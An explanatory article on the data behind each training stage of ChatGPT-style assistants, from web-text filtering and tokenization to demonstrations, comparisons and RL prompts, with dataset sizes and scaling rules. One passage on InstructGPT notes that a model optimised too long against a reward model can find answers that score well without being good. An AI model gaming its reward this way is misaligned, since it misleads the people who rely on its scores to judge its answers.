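# Web text, demonstrations, comparisons and prompts as training data for ChatGPT-style assistants

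## The four training stages and the dataset behind each

ChatGPT and similar assistants are large language models, programs that predict how a text continues. Developers train them in four stages, each with its own kind of data. The model first learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. It then learns to imitate answers that people have written. Next, people judge which of several answers to a request is better. In the last stage, the model gets requests without answers, writes its own and receives a score for each. Andrej Karpathy (2023) listed the four datasets in a table, with a rough size for each, in *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference. Karpathy worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the table became a common reference for how much data it takes to train an assistant.

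### Tokens, parameters and prediction

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces of text that the model reads and predicts as single units, and replaces each token with a whole number. A short, common word is usually one token and a long or rare word splits into several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

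Given some tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Intro to LLMs* (Karpathy, 2023), a later introductory talk, gives an example in which the network assigns "mat" a probability of 97% after the words "cat sat on a". To generate longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and the output at that point is gibberish. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that really does come next in the text, and measures the error as

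error = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For p = 0.97 the error is about 0.03, and for p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The training program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then moves on to more text. The text supplies its own correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and this is why the first dataset can be so much larger than the other three.

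### What goes into each stage and what comes out

The first stage is pretraining, and its dataset is web text together with smaller collections such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Karpathy's two examples were GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, and Meta's LLaMA (2023), whose largest version has 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA is more powerful than GPT-3 despite having far fewer parameters, which Karpathy attributed to its longer training. Pretraining uses nearly all of the computing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard pipeline that still starts from raw, unlabelled text, often trillions of tokens.

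Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. If someone requests a poem about bread and cheese, a base model may well continue with more requests, since lists of requests are common on the web. The user can get around this by typing the opening of a document that would naturally contain the poem, or a made-up conversation in which an assistant has already answered a few questions helpfully. Karpathy said the second method is possible but does not work very well in practice.

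Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It consists of fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from its existing parameters instead of random numbers.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt, the text of a user's request, with an answer for the model to imitate. In the example on Karpathy's slides, the user requests a short introduction to "monopsony", a market with only one buyer, with examples from the labour market and references to research. The answer is a paragraph of the kind a good assistant would return. Contractors write such answers under long instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still trains by predicting the next token, as in the first stage, but on this new text. The resulting SFT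 model answers questions, and a company could release it without further training. As far as Karpathy knew, most of the assistants that people could try in May 2023 had gone no further than this stage, the exceptions being OpenAI's own and Anthropic's Claude.

The third stage, reward modelling, produces a model for scoring answers rather than an assistant. The SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to the prompt is better than another. Developers use the comparisons to train the reward model, which is typically a copy of the SFT model with its last layer changed to output a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models,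 defines the difference between two scores as the natural logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. An answer that scores 1.0 higher than another should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last and needs only a prompt dataset, a collection of requests without answers. The model being trained starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a complete answer to a prompt, called a rollout, and the reward model, whose parameters are now fixed, scores it. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely and those of low-scoring ones less likely, so the model learns from text it wrote itself. In Karpathy's slide, three rollouts score 1.0, −1.2 and 0.2. Training makes the first clearly more likely, the second less likely and the third slightly more likely.

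A reward model is only an approximation of what people prefer, and a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had the training maximise

score − β × ln(p_RL / p_SFT)

in place of the bare score. Here p_RL is the probability of the answer under the model in training, p_SFT is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets how heavily drifting away from the SFT model counts against an answer. They also found that reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, among them reading comprehension and translation from French. To repair most of the damage they mixed pretraining text back in. The final stage of InstructGPT thus ran on two of the four datasets at once, which a tidy table with one dataset per stage cannot show.

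The training sequence improved the model's answers, at least according to the contractors whose judgements went into it. These contractors, whom OpenAI calls labelers, preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of direct comparisons. From worst to best, the order was GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning.

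The number of training stages depends partly on how they are grouped. *SoK* (2023), on memorization in language models, has three because it groups reward modelling and reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). More recent pipelines have well over four. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, has eight stages of post-training alone.

### Karpathy's table

The slide has a column for each stage and rows for the dataset, training method, resulting model and notes. People usually quote its dataset sizes as trillions of words of web text, 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations, 100,000 to 1 million comparisons and 10,000 to 100,000 prompts. Karpathy did not read these sizes out. For the three post-training datasets, the only count he gave aloud was "tens of thousands" of demonstrations, and he mentioned the quantity and quality labels only for web text and demonstrations.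 The table below lists the quoted and spoken sizes separately.

| Dataset | Who makes it | Size usually quoted from the slide | Size in the spoken talk | Quantity and quality in the spoken talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who writes online, for their own reasons | Trillions of words | 300 billion tokens (GPT-3), 1.4 trillion tokens (LLaMA) | High quantity, low quality |
| Demonstrations | Contractors | 10,000 to 100,000 | "Tens of thousands" | Low quantity, high quality |
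| Comparisons | The SFT model writes the answers, contractors rank them | 100,000 to 1 million | No figure | No label |
| Prompts for RL | Contractors, in the usual version of the slide | 10,000 to 100,000 | "A large collection" | No label |

"Trillions of words" overstates the training data for both of Karpathy's examples. At three quarters of a word per token, LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens are roughly 1.05 trillion words, and the 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, the model on which InstructGPT was built, are about 225 billion words. The phrase fits LLaMA only with rounding up, and it is several times too high for GPT-3.

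Karpathy did not define "quality", but the word seems to cover both how much junk the text contains and how closely it resembles what an assistant should produce. Web pages contain a lot of junk, and even a well-written page is seldom the reply to a request. A demonstration is a direct example of what an assistant should produce, written by someone paid to do it. On that reading, low-quality web text is still useful, because nearly everything the model knows about the world has to come from it. A few tens of thousands of demonstrations could not hold that much.

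A month after the talk, *ChatGPT*, a set of teaching slides from Mohawk College in Canada (Scott, 2023), gave a very similar table with single numbers instead of ranges: 1 trillion tokens, 100,000 demonstrations, 1 million ratings of answers and 30,000 prompts. The figures for demonstrations and ratings are the top ends of the usual ranges. The figure for prompts almost certainly comes from InstructGPT, which is where most of these figures trace back to.

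### Where the sizes come from

Ouyang and colleagues reported how many prompts each InstructGPT dataset contained and who wrote them. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from a team of about 40 contractors, called labelers, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

| InstructGPT dataset | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | Training total | Validation total |
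|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| Prompts for RL | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 16,185 |

The researchers held back the validation prompts from training so they could check the models on unseen material. Many accounts of InstructGPT add these prompts to the training prompts without saying so, which gives "about 14,500" demonstrations (12,725 + 1,653 = 14,378) and "50,000" prompts with rankings (33,207 + 17,887 = 51,094). This makes little difference for demonstrations but inflates the training data for comparisons by half.

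The labelers thought up fewer separate tasks than the figure of 12,725 suggests. For part of the dataset, a labeler wrote one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with several worked examples. From K examples the researchers could make K demonstrations, each asking for one answer and showing the other K − 1 examples in the prompt. The median answer to a labeler-written prompt was 18 tokens, or about 13 or 14 words, much shorter than the paragraph on monopsony.

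Demonstration datasets usually contain 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and InstructGPT's is near the lower end. Other collections that were public by the spring of 2023 cover the rest of the range. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 demonstrations for Dolly. Alpaca had 52,000, generated by an OpenAI model. The volunteer project OpenAssistant had collected about 161,000 messages, enough for more than 80,000 pairs of prompt and answer.

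The figure of 33,207 for InstructGPT's comparison data is the number of prompts, not comparisons. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The training set must therefore have held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the exact number, but put it at an order of magnitude above the number of prompts. That agrees well with the quoted range of 100,000 to 1 million, as do the 318,000 comparisons that Anthropic reported in 2022 for its "constitutional AI" method. An AI model produced more than half of Anthropic's comparisons.

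Karpathy's range for RL prompts, 10,000 to 100,000, seems to be based on a single figure. InstructGPT used 31,144 prompts, which is close to the range's logarithmic midpoint of 31,623. Rounding this one well-known figure down and up to the nearest powers of ten gives the same range. The match could be a coincidence, and Karpathy may have had other cases in mind.

The table and the InstructGPT record differ on where these prompts came from. In the version of the slide that usually circulates, contractors wrote the prompts for reinforcement learning as well as the demonstrations. *How was ChatGPT trained*, a retelling of the talk for general readers, also attributes the prompts to contractors. It is weak evidence for the slide's wording because it retells the talk loosely, turning the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, one of LLaMA's sources, into "stock exchange materials". In speech,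 Karpathy mentioned only a large collection of prompts, without saying whose they were. InstructGPT's 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers.

These customers were trying out an early InstructGPT model in the Playground, a web page for entering prompts and seeing the model's responses. They repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might use what they typed to train later models. The researchers left out all data from customers' finished products. They also removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

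Labelers wrote 89% of the training prompts for the demonstrations, 20% for the comparisons and none for the final set of prompts. People who used plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions, because a base model handles them badly, so OpenAI had few real instructions to train on and asked the labelers to invent some. In early 2021, it gave customers a first model trained on the labelers' demonstrations. Those customers did type instructions, and their prompts made up most of the other two datasets. The later datasets therefore depend on the demonstrations, without which there would have been hardly any customer prompts to collect and no SFT model to write the answers that labelers ranked.

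### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT itself

OpenAI has not published the size of any dataset it used to turn a base model into ChatGPT, so none of the figures above describe ChatGPT. When it launched the assistant in November 2022, OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT demonstrations, which it converted into dialogue. For the comparisons, contractors chatted with the model and then ranked alternative versions of some of its replies.

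Karpathy said in his talk that OpenAI had released little about how it trained GPT-4, then its newest model, and he used GPT-3 and LLaMA to illustrate pretraining instead. His experimental evidence for the value of reinforcement learning came from the InstructGPT paper.

The table's kinds of data and order of stages are well supported, because OpenAI has described both. Its sizes, as a description of ChatGPT, are inferred from InstructGPT and a handful of other public datasets. Karpathy worked at OpenAI at the time and may have known the real numbers, so the ranges could be more accurate than the public data alone would justify, but the talk doesn't make clear whether he did. Based on OpenAI's account, ChatGPT probably had more than 12,725 demonstrations if they included InstructGPT's as well as the new conversations. OpenAI has not disclosed how many more, and Scott's round figure of 100,000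 is as compatible with that minimum as 20,000 would be.

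## Raw web text and how it becomes training tokens

Web text is by far the largest of the four datasets. Developers process it before a model trains on it, though people often call it raw. They strip the underlying code out of every page, discard most of the pages, and mix the rest with program code, books and scientific papers. In 2023, Karpathy called web text low in quality. In a later introductory talk, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, he said the processing aims to produce a "huge quantity of very high quality documents".

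OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers and publish little about how they process the pages they collect. Much fuller accounts come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its Olmo models with their training data.

### From web page to plain text

Most public datasets begin with pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2007. Its crawler starts from a few known pages, follows their links, then follows the links on the pages it finds. Common Crawl publishes a new release every month or two. According to Hugging Face, the April 2024 release holds 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes (about 424 trillion bytes) of HTML. Releases overlap because the crawler revisits the same sites.

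HTML is the code a browser uses to display a page. An extraction program has to find the article in it and leave out the menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl also supplies a ready-made text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text in it. To test whether this mattered, they trained models that differed only in their data, each with 1.71 billion parameters and about 28 billion training tokens. The models trained on text from a better extraction program, trafilatura, scored clearly higher on a set of eight standard tests. The team used the same design to judge every later step, and trained more than 70 models in all.

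Better extraction may help less when strict filtering follows it. In a comparison in *FLUX* (2026), one pipeline led another right after extraction but lost most of its lead after aggressive filtering. The choice of extraction program probably matters more for mathematics and code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company Reflection wrote its own program for Beam, a model it released in November 2026, because open-source ones often corrupt or drop formulas and code.

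### What the filters remove

Penedo and colleagues' dataset, FineWeb, draws on 96 Common Crawl releases. The first filter drops pages from a list of adult sites. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each page is in English, and only pages that score at least 65% are kept. A model trained on FineWeb alone would be poor at Spanish as a result. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition then remove pages that don't look like ordinary prose. These steps left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 20 trillion, and a second round of rules cut it to 15 trillion.

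The second round shows that much of this work is a trade-off between quality and quantity. One rule used to build an older dataset, C4, drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. It gave the biggest improvement of any C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with three milder rules. One drops a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

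FineWeb's published counts start only after the first filters. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) has counts from the beginning, in documents instead of tokens:

| Stage of Olmo 3's web data | Documents left | Share of previous stage | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion | | 100% |
| After address, length, repetition, spam and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15% | 15% |
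| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 77% | 3.9% |
| After removing passages repeated across documents | 9.67 billion | 99% | 3.8% |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion | 33% | 1.2% |

About one document in 80 reaches the model. The order of the steps changes how much each one seems to remove. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, which cuts 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion. Filtering with a list of web addresses then removes only about 5% of what is left.

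Standard filters also remove good text. Reflection tested the usual rules, which resemble those in FineWeb's first round, on mathematics, code and science pages that had passed its own more specialised checks. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group. Such rules filter out pages with too many symbols or short lines, which are common in formulas and code. FineWeb has probably lost a lot of technical text this way. Olmo 3's developers use similar rules, and they added a separate collection of mathematical web pages to their training data.

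### Copies and personal data

Finding near-copies among billions of pages by comparing every pair would take far too long. MinHash, the usual method, gives each document a short fingerprint instead. FineWeb's version takes every run of five consecutive words in the document, and passes all of them through 112 scrambling functions that turn text into numbers. For each function it keeps only the smallest number. If two documents share a fraction s of their five-word runs, each of the 112 numbers matches with probability s. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group, so

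probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% for three quarters and 98.8% for 85%.

When Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all 96 releases at once, models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens were hardly better than models trained on the data with all its copies. They had expected that removing more copies would always help. In one release from 2013, they found that the 10% that survived was worse training material than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online and turn up in many releases, while a page without any copy elsewhere is more likely to be junk. In the end, they removed copies only within each release.

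Olmo 3's developers also regard the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they removed copies across the whole collection, scored every remaining document for quality, and deliberately repeated the highest-scoring ones. This gives them more control over which text the model is trained on more than once.

Pipelines filter personal data less thoroughly than general descriptions suggest. Karpathy's later talk mentions filtering out addresses and social security numbers. In FineWeb, this step only masks email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean model's developers replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders so that the rest of the sentence remained usable.

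Olmo 3 filters personal information from its PDF documents more carefully. A language model checks the first page for government identity numbers, login details or sensitive facts about a named person, and another labels the type of document. The filter keeps a conference paper that lists its authors' names and employers, because its authors meant it for the public, but removes a bank statement with the same details. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

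### Mixing web pages with other sources

Karpathy's example of a finished mixture was LLaMA's, which was 67% Common Crawl and 15% C4. C4 is a filtered release of Common Crawl, so 82% of LLaMA's training text came from the same crawler. The other 18% was GitHub code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange.

Developers choose these percentages, which don't reflect how much of each kind of text exists. Olmo 3's developers chose theirs by experiment. They trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions. The formula favoured science, mathematics and software pages. When they tried the resulting web mixture on models with a billion parameters, the average result improved, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. In the final mixture, ordinary web pages make up 76% of the tokens, PDFs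 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks contribute only 0.04%.

Beam's mixture is much further from a plain sample of the web, so "web text" describes it only loosely. General web pages make up 40% of its training tokens, code 35%, and science and technical material 24%. Some of the code and science also comes from web pages, so the web's total share is higher than 40%.

### From text to tokens and training batches

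The usual way to choose a vocabulary of tokens is byte pair encoding. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program counts the pairs of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text, replaces the most common pair with a new symbol wherever it occurs, and then repeats the process.

For instance, take the 14 characters of "banana bandana". The commonest pair is "a" followed by "n", which occurs four times, so "an" becomes a symbol. Now "b" followed by "an" occurs twice, as does "an" followed by "a". Merging first one and then the other gives

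ban | ana | (space) | ban | d | ana

which is six symbols instead of 14. A real vocabulary comes from tens of thousands of such merges. GPT-4 has 100,277 tokens, about twice as many as GPT-3. A bigger vocabulary makes the same text shorter, and this matters because the amount of text a model can take in at once has a limit in tokens.

Token counts from different models are not quite comparable, because their tokenizers differ. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the larger models share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, while the smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 and needs more tokens for the same text. The tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens cover more text than 12.5 trillion ordinary ones.

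Finally, a program joins the documents end to end, with a special token marking the end of each, and cuts the result into rows of equal length. Many rows form a batch. Each of Beam's rows has 16,384 tokens, and each batch has about 50 million. The training program adjusts the parameters once per batch, so training on Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens takes roughly 470,000 adjustments.

### The next-token loss

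The loss for a whole text is the average of the error for a single token, −ln(p), over all its T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

The vertical bar means "given". Here is the calculation for "Cheese comes from milk.", with invented but realistic probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
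| Cheese | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| comes | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| from | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| milk | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 2.78 |

An average loss of 2.78 is equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens at each step, since e^2.78 ≈ 16. An untrained model with GPT-3's vocabulary spreads its probability about evenly over 50,257 tokens, so its loss is about 10.8.

Each adjustment of the parameters changes the probabilities only a little. In an example from *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, the correct next token has a probability of 3%, which one adjustment might raise to 4%. That would lower the error for this token from 3.51 to 3.22. This happens at every position in the batch at once.

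### What the base model gains and lacks

The cheese sentence shows why a model learns so much from such a simple objective. The model needs some grammar to expect "from" after "comes", and a fact about food to expect "milk". Trillions of tokens include sentences whose next word depends on arithmetic, French vocabulary or what a line of code does, and the model can only keep lowering the loss by getting better at all of these. Karpathy described the objective as forcing the model to learn a huge number of tasks at once. Olmo 3's larger base model, with 32 billion parameters, solves 81% of the school maths problems in a test called GSM8K and 66% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Part of this ability comes from a late stage of training on text that its developers picked or generated for such skills.

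The same objective explains why a base model may answer Karpathy's request for a poem about bread and cheese with more requests. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Suppose that of every 100 web pages with such a line, 80 continue with another request and five with a poem. The best possible prediction then gives a poem a probability of about 5%. More web text of the same kind would not fix this, because it would only make the prediction more accurate. The base model has learned how poems are written, but not to treat a request as something to fulfil.

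A model's knowledge stops at the date of the last crawl, which was December 2024 for Olmo 3's web pages and March 2026 for Motif 3.

Matching the variety of the web can be useful. In 2023, Karpathy still preferred base models for generating more examples of something, such as invented Pokémon names, because their output is more varied than that of models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why the amount runs to trillions

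A model with more parameters can store more and predict better, but only if there is enough text to set those parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. Training takes roughly

computing = 6 × parameters × tokens

operations, so with a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as much text. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained to test it, and now use it as a unit. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), for example, "1× Chinchilla" for a model with 1.5 billion parameters means 30 billion tokens.

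For a model with 10 billion parameters, the rule gives 200 billion tokens. The same amount of compute could train a model with 40 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, or one with 2.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. According to the rule, both would have a higher loss than the 10-billion-parameter model.

Under the rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as were used. LLaMA's largest version was trained on almost exactly the recommended amount. This difference supports Karpathy's explanation of why LLaMA, the smaller model, was better.

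Developers have since trained models on far more text than the rule recommends, because the rule minimises only the compute used in training. Generating each token also takes compute, roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. In the example above, the model with 2.5 billion parameters would be somewhat worse than the one with 10 billion, but each answer would take about a quarter as much compute. A company that expects many users can keep training the small model on more text until it is good enough, which uses extra compute during training but saves more when the model answers users. The *K2-Horizon* model with 3.8 billion parameters is an extreme case. It trained on 22 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times the roughly 75 billion recommended by the rule.

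The rule is harder to apply to most large models from 2025 and 2026 because they are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. The table gives both ratios.

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens per parameter (per parameter used) |
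|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| LLaMA, largest version | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 65 billion | 22 |
| *Kimi K2* | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 16 (480) |
| *Olmo 3*, larger version | 2025 | 5.5 trillion | 32 billion | 170 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger version | 2026 | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 21 (670) |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 501 billion (23 billion) | 47 (1,020) |
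| *K2-Horizon*, 3.8 billion version | 2026 | 22 trillion | 3.8 billion | 5,800 |

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 appear to follow the rule closely when all their parameters are counted, but they were trained on 24 and 34 times as many tokens as it recommends for the parameters they use for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from models that use every parameter for every token, so neither count is obviously right. Reflection plans its experiments by the number of parameters used for each token.

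The number of training tokens grew 110-fold from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4, and about 24-fold from LLaMA to DeepSeek-V4. Most of that growth had happened by 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 36 trillion tokens. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, so the apparent slowdown may be limited to developers that do. Still, those developers now put a lot of effort into getting more out of the text they have.

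### Experiments on filtering

FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, is the clearest evidence that selection matters. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with an emphasis on school-level knowledge. They trained a small classifier on the ratings and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

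They then trained two identical models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, the FineWeb model scored 33% and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37%. The gain is larger than it looks because guessing scores 25%. On ARC, a test of school science questions, the scores were 46% and 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model did slightly worse on HellaSwag, and stricter filtering thresholds lowered that score much further. FineWeb-Edu has more text about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on it also predicts general web text and social media less well than one trained on all of FineWeb. The classifier selects text that improves exam scores, which is only one meaning of quality.

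In DataComp-LM, a public benchmark from 2024, teams compete by changing only the training data, while the models and training recipe stay fixed. The organisers built their own dataset using a classifier that selects pages resembling good answers to questions. The classifier's positive examples came from a collection of instructions with AI-written answers and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this data scored 64% on MMLU. This kind of filtering selects web pages partly because they resemble what an assistant should write, so it makes the web text more similar to demonstrations before fine-tuning.

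Reflection's researchers tested DataComp-LM's classifier against their own in 2026. They sorted the same English web pages into quality levels with each classifier, repeated the better levels on the same schedule, and trained models of increasing size. Training with DataComp-LM's classifier needed about 35% more compute than training with Reflection's to reach the same loss on general web text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did worse on a separate set of hand-picked good and bad pages, where it was hardly better than chance. The comparison favours Reflection somewhat, because Reflection chose the test pages and the definition of quality, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier was never meant to judge pages in general. The compute difference is better evidence because it comes from models trained on the data.

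The *Beam Model Technical Report* also shows that the best filter setting in small experiments may not hold for large ones. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty quality levels of equal size and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best for the smallest models and the top six for the largest, and the company kept nine for Beam itself. A longer training run needs more text, and a very strict filter forces it to repeat the same pages too often. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens were ample for a run of 350 billion, but a run of 20 trillion would have to go through them more than 15 times.

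### Repeating text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues tested how many times text can be repeated in training before it stops helping. They used the same amount of computing to train models on fresh text and on smaller, repeated datasets. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. The benefit of further passes shrank quickly and eventually disappeared.

Current practice stays close to this. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, for an average of 1.7 passes. It made about 1.5 passes over English web text and 2.3 over code. Olmo 3's developers repeat no document more than seven times. To get 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, they found it better to take several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other good pages than to take the best quarter once.

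Similarly, Reflection found that repeating the best pages up to about twice was roughly 10% more efficient than treating all nine quality levels equally. These results suggest that training again on a very good page helps more than training on a mediocre one for the first time, at least for the first few repeats.

### The stock of public text and synthetic additions

Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for poor-quality text and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing as before. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate.

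In practice developers run short much earlier, because their filters are so strict. Beam's pipeline began with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other crawlers, and 97 billion remained after it removed exact copies. The English pages among these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies left 53 trillion, filtering with simple rules left 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers left 9.7 trillion. Olmo 3's pool of English web text is 8.1 trillion tokens. *Gaperon* (2025) started from a collection that held 4.83 trillion tokens after near-copies were removed across 99 Common Crawl releases. The figures differ mainly because the developers applied different standards for what to keep, but they all suggest that the crawlable web holds roughly 5 to 10 trillion tokens of good English text by present standards. Developers who train on 20 or 30 trillion tokens have to get the rest from other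 languages, code, scanned documents, repeated data or machine-generated text.

Developers now supplement web text with large amounts of text generated by language models. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's corpus are synthetic. Some synthetic text is rewritten from real pages, for example a web page on mathematics turned into a clean worked solution. Rewriting can produce as many tokens as a developer is willing to pay for, but it adds no facts to the original page, so it increases the amount of text more than the amount of information. This matters less for skills such as mathematics or programming, because a model can generate new exercises and a program can often check the answers.

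Olmo 3's developers tested many such datasets one at a time. They trained an existing base model on 10 billion more tokens, usually half from the dataset being tested and half from ordinary web text. After training on a mix that included 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten mathematical pages, the model scored 27 points higher on GSM8K and 18.5 points higher on MATH, a test of competition problems. These gains are relative to the model before the extra training, so more training alone, rather than the rewritten pages, may account for a small part of them.

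Rewriting general web pages worked less well. NVIDIA had released a collection of web text rewritten in five ways. Only the version that turned pages into varied questions and answers did better than real pages from the top 5% for quality. Its advantage was less than two points on two groups of tests, and there was no difference on a third. The other four versions, which included summaries and lists of facts, did worse than real text. Rephrasing evidently helps much more when it turns the text into exercises for the model than when it only restates the page.

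Machine-written text also gets into web datasets unintentionally. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in successive crawls and found signs of more AI text in the recent ones. Nobody can reliably detect it on individual pages. FineWeb has grown from 15 trillion to more than 18.5 trillion tokens with the addition of newer crawls, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page.

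Some developers now add demonstrations before the base model is finished. Olmo 3's base model goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, between the main pretraining run and a last stage that adds long documents. About 1.1 billion of the midtraining tokens come from a collection of instructions and answers that the Allen Institute had made for supervised fine-tuning. A.X K2's later pretraining data likewise includes text in the format of demonstrations, so that the model already follows instructions to some extent when fine-tuning starts.

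## Demonstrations of good answers

OpenAI paid people to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT, while many developers now get theirs from other language models.

### How OpenAI's contractors wrote them

Ouyang and colleagues chose their roughly 40 labelers with a screening test. Applicants marked texts that contained sensitive material and ranked model answers, and the pass mark was roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgements. Applicants also wrote answers to a few delicate requests, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, with a pass mark of roughly 6. Finally, applicants listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The test did not cover knowledge of subjects such as law or programming.

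Three quarters of the 19 labelers who answered a later survey were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. The researchers acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of this group and of OpenAI's own staff, rather than human values in general.

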